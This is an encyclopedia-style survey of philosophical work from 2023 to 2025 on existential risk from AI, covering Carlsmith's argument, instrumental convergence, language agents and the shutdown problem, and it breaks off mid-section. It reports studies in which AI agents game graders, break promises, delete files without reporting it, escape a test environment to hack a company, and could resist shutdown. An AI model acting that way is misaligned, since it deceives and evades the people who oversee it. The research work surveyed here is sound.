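# Analytic philosophers on existential risk from AI, 2023 to 2025

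## Carlsmith's argument, the 2023 fellowship and the special issue

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A few philosophers shaped the debate from the start, but they were exceptions in analytic philosophy, the argument-centred tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. Many more joined the debate between 2023 and 2025, some to defend the worry and some to attack it. In 2025, one issue of a leading general philosophy journal carried 22 papers on AI safety.

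Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can make and carry out complex plans across most kinds of task. The central fear is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, illustrates this with examples from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Developers rewarded one system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to win races, but it learned to steer in circles and pick up points indefinitely. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

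Those are nuisances, but two further claims are supposed to show how something of the same kind could become a catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a system would not lose a bad goal just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or pay for computing. If both claims hold, a capable misaligned system may well turn to power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom of action in ways people did not intend.

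These ideas predate 2023. The statistician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. David Chalmers set out a numbered argument in 2010 that human-level AI would lead before long to systems far beyond the human level. Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality and convergence theses in a 2012 article and published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The later debate also had a complete argument for catastrophe with a probability attached to every step, which these earlier works had not offered.

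### Six premises and a product

Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They *plan*, using models of the world to make and carry out plans. And they are *strategically aware*, meaning that their models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people.

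Each premise is about the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
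| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The report's estimate of about 5% is the product of its probabilities for the six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

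On the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power improperly on any input, especially if developers keep searching for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at. But for this premise, a system only has to behave properly in the situations it will actually meet, and people may be able to limit its abilities, monitor it, and train hard against any power-seeking they can see. The premise also requires misaligned systems to look good enough to deploy. A system could deceive developers by pretending to be better aligned than it is, though Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that they will be watching for. Developers could also be tempted to deploy a misaligned system for commercial gain. Carlsmith puts the premise's probability a little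 below even odds.

In discussing the fourth and fifth premises, Carlsmith places his hope mainly in correction. Weaker systems would probably fail first and less harmfully, and people would respond with recalls, laws and changed practices. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far short of disempowering everyone. But he thinks correction could fail because many actors are involved, some are less cautious than others, and capabilities may rise too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures. Unlike Good's and Chalmers's arguments, his does not depend on an explosive rise in capabilities. He admits that he has not thought very much about the sixth premise.

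Carlsmith describes the 5% as unstable and subjective. Using low and high estimates for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. He also condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, published by Oxford University Press in September 2025. The book's three editors included David Thorstad, one of the argument's harshest critics.

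### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy solicited outside reviews of the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, with a table of their probability estimates. Three of the reviewers were academic philosophers, and their estimates differed widely.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
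|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Tarsney is close to Carlsmith on almost every premise. His most distinctive doubt is about the last one, because in some of the scenarios where AI systems take power from people, perhaps people ought to have given it to them. Wallace's low total is a little misleading because it comes mostly from timing. He gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If Carlsmith's 65% replaces that figure and the rest of Wallace's stay the same, the product is about 11%, twice Carlsmith's own. Wallace's deeper objection was that people would probably learn how such systems' goals work as they learned how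 to build them at all.

Thorstad's overall estimate is much further from Carlsmith's, at about 230,000 times smaller. Nearly all of the gap comes from two premises: his estimate is 400 times smaller for the difficulty of alignment and 80 times smaller for the step from large-scale damage to permanent disempowerment. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and has kept asking for one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis strongly enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

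At the other end, Nate Soares put the risk above 77%. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made his own estimate in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then thought it should be nearer 4%.

### Does multiplying bias the answer?

The multiplication is sound, because the probability that six claims are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Any bias must come from the estimates, and Carlsmith names two ways it could. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. People also dislike giving any claim a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The product is also only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since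 a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises his overall estimate to 12%, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to under 2%. Someone who is slightly but consistently reluctant to give high probabilities could therefore halve the overall estimate without noticing.

Carlsmith checked his estimate by restating the argument in three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gives about 5%, and by restating it as an argument that things will go well. He concedes that this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in the original six steps and had made the numbers agree. The reviews are better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the fallacy, gave six figures that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Soares, whose review appeared as *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is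 power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), gave only three probabilities. He also thought Carlsmith had split the wrong outcome into stages. In his view, survival requires many things to go right, so its probability should be the product of many factors. This is a fair point about the method, because whichever outcome an author splits into stages will tend to look less likely.

Still, the format cannot explain most of the disagreement. It changed Kokotajlo's estimate by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of millions. Combining premises would not remove the problem either, because, as Carlsmith says, a short argument can obscure how many separate things have to happen. His six steps probably lower the estimate somewhat, but they also show where Thorstad and Soares disagree, which a single number would not.

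### From the report to the journals

Other writers soon took Carlsmith's premises as the standard form of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his in an appendix. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reworked his numbers for language agents, programs that call a large language model repeatedly to plan and act. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford research agenda, lists his chapter as an example of modelling a threat and says the institute is just as interested in careful work against such risks.

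The *Philosophy Compass* survey introduces the argument to philosophers with no background in the subject. Bales and colleagues break it into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. They report Carlsmith's revised figure next to Thorstad's scepticism and advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. They judge the whole matter "unsettled", and their sharpest criticism is that neither camp has said enough about the crucial question of which goals future systems will really have.

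Two of the survey's three authors, William D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, had spent much of 2023 in San Francisco on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit founded by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. In its *Research Fellow* advertisement, the center offered eight places from 9 January to 4 August 2023, each with a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing. Applicants needed a philosophy doctorate, finished or in progress, but did not need experience with AI. One suggested topic was whether the existing literature on existential risk had substantial flaws.

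Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to support the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the grant to February 2023. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems stand up to inputs designed to make them fail) and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so the philosophy cost less than the full amount. The eight advertised places come to $640,000.

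The best record of the fellowship's output, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, lists eighteen papers. In May and June 2023 the fellows posted drafts on whether an AI that follows strict moral rules would be safe, on AI systems whose goal is to be shut down, and on instrumental convergence. *AI & Society* published Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper on language agents in August, and Elliott Thornley released a draft of his theorems on the shutdown problem in October. Some of the work had nothing to do with catastrophe. Jacqueline Harding, for instance, wrote about what it means for a language model to represent something.

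### How much was due to ChatGPT?

Philosophers began turning to the subject before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the release cannot explain how the turn began. Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace had all reviewed Carlsmith by the end of 2021. The Center for AI Safety posted the advertisement for its philosophy fellowship on 23 August 2022, and Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) publicised it on 7 September in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*. Applications closed on 7 October, and the visiting weekend for selected candidates was set for 18 to 20 November. Thorstad's working paper against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, dates from the same November, so he must have done most of the work on it before ChatGPT's release.

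Funding and a few institutions better explain how this literature began. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, solicited the reviews and then funded the fellowship. The number of papers is therefore weak evidence that philosophers had independently become alarmed, though the funding is no objection to anyone's argument, and Open Philanthropy also sought out the critics. Carlsmith raised a similar caution about himself, noting that the people he discussed AI risk with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

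ChatGPT may still have influenced the later work. The call for papers for the special issue went out in June 2023, when the fellows were also writing for newspapers and appearing on radio. Language agents became a topic of debate only once language models were good enough to build them on. But nobody has shown how many of the later papers would have been written without ChatGPT.

### The special issue

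The call for papers named Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks as editors of a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, with submissions due on 1 November 2023. The finished issue, volume 182, number 7, is dated July 2025. A contents list in the Digitale Bibliotheek of the Dutch national library shows 22 papers over nearly 600 pages.

The Center for AI Safety counts the issue among the fellowship's results. Seven of the issue's 22 first authors are named in the fellowship's news: D'Alessandro, Dmitri Gallow, Goldstein, Harding, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Thornley. At least four of their papers seem to have started as drafts announced there. This count leaves out co-authors such as Kirk-Giannini, who wrote with Harding, so the number of fellows in the issue is probably higher. Three more first authors, Benjamin Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad, had reviewed Carlsmith's report.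 The issue is therefore a poor sample of the profession's views, though its papers do not all take the same position.

About a dozen of the papers directly concern existential risk. Gallow and Sharadin examine instrumental convergence, Adam Bales asks whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility, and Maarten Boudry's paper is about what natural selection can and cannot teach us about AI. Goldstein, Thornley and Sven Neth write about switching AI systems off. Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up gradually. Frank Hong argues that AI should not replace humanity, and D'Alessandro asks whether rule-based ethics would make AI safe. *AI Safety*, a 2024 preprint with Herman Cappelen as first author, compares safety work to helping a rock climber who is bound to fall. It argues that, under certain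 assumptions, protection that lets the climber get higher only makes the fall worse.

The other ten or so papers cover different subjects. Rachel Rudolph's is about bias in machine learning, and Levinstein's is about the failure of attempts to build a lie detector for language models. Tarsney, who is concerned partly with political misinformation, proposes standards on deception for AI-generated content that are stricter than those for people. Iason Gabriel and Tan Zhi-Xuan ask what AI should align with, and Long asks whether safety measures conflict with the welfare of AI systems. Ariela Tubert's paper has the phrase "existentialist risk", not "existential risk", in its title.

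The special issue opens with *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025), which defends the Safety Conception, the view that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most researchers would agree if asked, but that many do not act accordingly. Some treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Both approaches marginalize work on bias, privacy or misinformation.

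They use conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept would be best to have, whatever people currently mean by the word. They argue that the broad concept reveals what the different kinds of research have in common and makes funders and governments judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. In practice, it would bring people who study social harms into political discussions of AI safety, alongside those who study catastrophes.

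Defenders of the narrower usage could reply that an existential catastrophe would be permanent, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time, and that work on preventing one may need its own methods and institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can grant most of this. A specialism can have its own methods inside a larger field, as the study of epidemics does within medicine. Under their proposal, anyone can still argue that catastrophic risks deserve the most money, but they can't settle that question by definition.

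## Would AI agents seek power?

Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to seek power largely because of instrumental convergence, since power would help with almost any goal. But Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, both point out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims: that things like money, technology and survival would be useful to an agent, and that the agent would pursue them. Any forecast of what AI systems will do needs the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more.

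### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia has desires and that they are drawn at random from all the desires an agent could have. He represents them with a function that gives each possible world (each way things could turn out) a number for how well it satisfies Sia. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same expected value for every world, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how probable each world is if Sia performs the act.

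"Instrumental Divergence", by J. Dmitri Gallow, considers Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent agent whose desires are selected at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant.

With three or more acts to choose from, Sia has a small bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the utilities of the worlds all come from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. An act that is certain to produce one world has that world's utility, while an act that might produce many worlds has an average of their utilities, which tends to be less extreme. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ√ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability of each world given the act. This is σ for a certain act and σ√(4 × 1/16), or σ/2, for an act with four equally likely results. Acts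 with a wider spread are more often the best or worst available, so Sia is more likely to choose them. The difference can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing each of three such acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Two more biases appear when one choice leads to another. In one of Gallow's decision trees, Sia first chooses whether to keep or change its desires, then picks prize *a* or prize *b*. If it changes them, the new desires will make it pick *a*. Sia may care whether its desires changed, so the two ways of getting *a* count as different outcomes.

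| Sia's desires | Prize | Chance that this is the outcome Sia now likes best |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | *a* | 1/3 |
| Kept | *b* | 1/3 |
| Changed | *a* | 1/3 |

If Sia's values for the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the one Sia likes best. Two of the three are possible only if Sia keeps its desires, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Sia is biased towards keeping its options open for much the same reason. If it can have one of five prizes, offered one per day, it takes the first only if it likes that prize best, so it waits with probability 4/5.

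Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible later choices, so a Sia with randomly drawn desires will probably play. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, since Sia can't easily foresee what a smarter version of itself would do. And a bias towards an act doesn't make it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

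Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On the other side, a commenter told Gallow online that most random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favour in the case at issue.

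### What does it take to promote a goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether extreme resources would be useful to most agents. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Whether it does depends on what promoting a goal is.

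Sharadin concludes that doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other would. If we say only that an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, we need a baseline, and doing nothing doesn't work as one. If a job applicant will get the job unless they contact the department, doing nothing promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds counterexamples to other baselines too.

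Sharadin argues that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't help with many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers the rival view that an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and thinks this view supports Bostrom's argument no better.

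The gum example isn't decisive. An agent that cares only about the probability of success could use the extra money to guard against a closed shop or a thief, which would slightly raise its chance of success. Sharadin's better answer is that such reasons to seek more money are probably very weak. For most modest goals, the time and risk involved in gathering a fortune would outweigh the gain.

### A partial defence

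Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. On his simplest definition, one branch of a decision tree gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers, and more. He proves that an agent whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, is more likely than not to take the branch with more power. If that branch widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing might, the agent takes it with probability 1.

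These results give some support to the familiar examples. Survival rarely takes any option away, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Free information doesn't take options away either, because the agent can always ignore it.

Gallow gets even odds and Tarsney doesn't, mainly because they count outcomes differently. Gallow treats calculating pi after taking over the world and calculating pi without doing so as different outcomes, since an AI might care which happens. Two acts then never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney lets different branches lead to the same outcome. His theorems therefore fit agents that care only about results, and fit less well if AI systems also care about how they get them. Tarsney admits he hasn't settled this, but he suspects that people who know nothing about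 an agent's goals should think it as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it.

Real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney shows that they often can't be ranked by how much power they give the agent. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The other choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

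| Agent's goals | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first branch, and one that is hard to please takes the second. Without knowing more about how random agents' goals arise, nobody can predict which branch they will tend to choose.

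Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless seeking it had very serious drawbacks or their prospects were already good. The thesis matters much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals. So it is most worrying if AI systems are already capable enough to take over, and whether they are is a separate claim.

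Tarsney also does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Developers train them for particular tasks, and Gallow agrees that this could make some goals much more likely than others. He ends by calling for empirical work on what goals AI systems will have.

### The case for language agents

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) think that people can largely choose an agent's goals if they build it in the right way. Their main example in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* comes from Park and colleagues, who built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote an early version of the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest.

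Each Smallville agent starts with a written backstory describing its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. A language model, GPT-3.5, scores these memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. In a step called reflection, it also writes more general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships. The model then drafts a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. The plan goes into the same file, so anyone can find out what the agent is trying to do by reading it. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

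Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three problems. One is reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers want. Researchers once wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, the researchers could write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the language model would not treat flipping a brick as stacking it.

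In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happens to work during training. Researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, they found it had also learned the goal of collecting keys. This kind of mistake could matter a great deal if a system learned to seek power, rather than keys, for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say a language agent would avoid the mistake because people can tell it that keys are only for opening chests.

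The third problem they discuss is uninterpretability, when people can't understand why a system does what it does. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that live commentators thought was a blunder but that proved pivotal to its win. A language agent, by contrast, writes down its goals and plans in English. Its language model is still a neural network that nobody fully understands, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that people's neurons are hard to understand too, and we still explain people's actions by their reasons.

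### How much lower would the risk be?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that AGI arrives, so they drop Carlsmith's first two premises and use the other four, whose combined probability gives a risk of about 10%. They think language agents lower two of the four probabilities "very substantially" and one "moderately", and they consider two interpretations of those terms.

| Premise, given AGI | Carlsmith | Larger cuts | Smaller cuts |
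|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This grows until it disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The larger cuts reduce the risk 200-fold and the smaller ones about 5-fold. Neither matches their main claim of a roughly 10-fold reduction. If the middle probability is cut by a quarter, a 10-fold reduction requires cutting each of the other two by a little under two-thirds. The answer depends heavily on what "very substantially" means, and the examples give no independent reason to choose 10-fold.

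The 0.05% figure also requires near-certainty that AGI will be a language agent. According to the paper, its revised probabilities allow for the chance that it won't be. But if that chance is just 1%, and other kinds of AGI carry Carlsmith's 10% risk, those other kinds alone would contribute 0.1%, twice the supposed total. The 1.9% figure is much easier to defend.

### Hidden goals, unfaithful reasoning and misuse

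A language agent might write down one goal while the model inside it has another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own ends. They argue that the model would have no reason to mislead and wouldn't know how, because nobody tells it that its answers are steering an agent. Running the agent also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also suggest having an older, trusted model check every plan.

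The written reasoning might also not be the real reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that language models would argue for an answer the prompt had nudged them towards, without mentioning the nudge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that a language agent wouldn't get biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. This reply is weak because a prompt is only one of the things that can influence a model without appearing in what it writes. A commenter on the Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contest entry asked a related question about how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture.

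Inchul Yum (2024) accepts that language agents are easier to align but thinks this makes them dangerous, because malicious people can also use an AI system that reliably does what it is told. Yum lists good results of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and surveillance. He judges that the bad outweigh the good, and extends the argument to alignment work in general.

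In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that most of the items on the list would happen whether or not anyone solves alignment, so Yum should count only the difference alignment makes. The list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum says that misaligned systems are often fairly harmless, but his examples are things like comically bad translations, whereas the worry is about capable agents. Kirk-Giannini is right that Yum hasn't shown alignment to be harmful overall. But Kirk-Giannini doesn't estimate the extra misuse either, and the figures of 0.05% and 1.9% leave misuse out.

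### What happened to language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini correctly predicted that the leading AI agents would be built on language models, as they are in 2026. They also foresaw that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or trial and error, and suggested adding separate modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow jobs. Developers went further and used reinforcement learning on the language models themselves. By 2025, TIME was reporting that they were using it on a large scale to train agents. This reintroduces the problems of reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, because training now rewards the model for scoring well, whatever goal someone later types in.

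In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

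| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions had no safety training, so they weren't the model the public used, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. But the two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, which is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the behaviour. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number while attached data showed that the grader would reward an even one. The model explicitly disregarded the user, even though it had a clear goal in plain English, which was supposed to be the remedy.

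The evidence on reading an agent's reasoning is more mixed. The late o3 version often said openly that it was breaking its promise, which gives some support to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never put the thought into words. This weakens the reply about hidden goals, which relied on the model knowing little about its own situation. Asking agents afterwards is also unreliable. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five leading models took banned shortcuts, and when asked about the shortcuts, they called them wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating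 cheated* (2026). The institute says its "cheating" label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. All of these agents are built on language models, so building an agent on a language model isn't enough to make it behave well. The low scores show that developers can make cheating rare, at least on tests like these. They are weaker evidence about the models'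 goals because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, a model whose goal is to please graders may also do well on safety tests.

Cheating on a task falls far short of seeking power over people. The closest case so far came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents gained unauthorized access to pursue a very limited goal, which is the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. But this is only one case, and the test itself was about hacking.

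The later evidence mostly undermines the claim that language agents are easy to align, but it does less to undermine the claim that people can catch dangerous plans by reading them. If we restore Carlsmith's figures for alignment but keep the smaller of the two reductions for catching power-seeking before it spreads, the risk given AGI is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 4.9%. That is half of Carlsmith's figure and more than twice the higher of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two figures.

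## The shutdown problem

Spotting a dangerous plan only helps if people can then stop the agent that made it. The obvious way is to switch it off, but an agent with goals of its own may prefer to stay on. Nate Soares and three co-authors posed this as a research problem in "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper. They wanted agents that let programmers alter them or turn them off, don't deceive or manipulate the programmers, repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as they develop.

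Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, narrows this to the puzzle of designing an agent that meets three requirements. It must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can't resist shutdown because it doesn't represent the possibility of being shut down. But an agent that browses the web, runs code and understands its situation could copy itself to another server or talk people out of pressing the button. If the only safe agents developers know how to make aren't useful, some developers will probably build useful but unsafe ones instead.

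Thornley calls his approach constructive decision theory. He asks how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, whereas decision theorists usually study how people choose or how rational people would choose. He lists formal conditions on an agent's preferences, proves what follows from them, then looks for a condition that developers could train a useful agent to violate. Soares and his co-authors had proved similar results for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents.

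### Three theorems

Suppose an agent has three options. Leave means leaving the button alone, in which case the agent expects someone to press it with probability 50%. Prevent lowers that probability to 10%, and Cause raises it to 90%. (The proof depends only on the order of these probabilities.) An agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed chooses Prevent, because that gives it a 90% chance of that outcome, compared with 50% from Leave and 10% from Cause. An agent that prefers what happens when someone presses the button chooses Cause.

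Thornley's First Theorem proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
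- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent could still leave the button alone if it had no preference about the outcome. The Second Theorem shows that this would be rare if the agent's preferences are also complete. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option makes the agent prefer that option.

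Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might have a short or a long run before shutdown, and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 3. It must then prefer a short run with 5 facts to the long run with 3, and a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 4. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could lead it to prevent or cause shutdown.

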